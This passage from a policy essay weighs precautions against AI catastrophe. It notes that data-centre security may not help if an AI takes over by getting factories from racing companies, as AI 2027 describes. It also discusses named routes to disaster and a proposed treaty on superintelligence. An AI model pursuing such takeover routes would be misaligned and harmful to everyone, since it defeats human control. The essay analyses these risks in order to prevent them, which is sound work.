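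Cheap preparations are easy to justify under almost anyone's estimate of the risk. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends that officials identify practical steps they can take now, whether or not they expect AI to advance quickly. After the events of 2026, security against stolen weights and intrusions hardly needs a takeover scenario to justify it.

More expensive measures are harder to assess than the formula suggests. Estimating *r* requires some idea of how the disaster would happen, and, as *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out, a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. Letting only governments and a few trusted companies use the most powerful models might prevent a terrorist attack, but it would also concentrate power. If *AI 2027* is right about how an AI would take over, better data-centre security would achieve little,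 because the AI gets its factories from people who are racing their rivals. An agreement between those rivals would help far more.

Not building a superintelligence would block every route to takeover at once, so this precaution doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say how a superintelligence would win, so they propose an international treaty that would restrict research into superintelligence and monitor the most powerful chips. Vermeer's team named specific routes, so it could recommend fewer nuclear weapons, controls on potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence, but they would do nothing about a route the team had not thought of.
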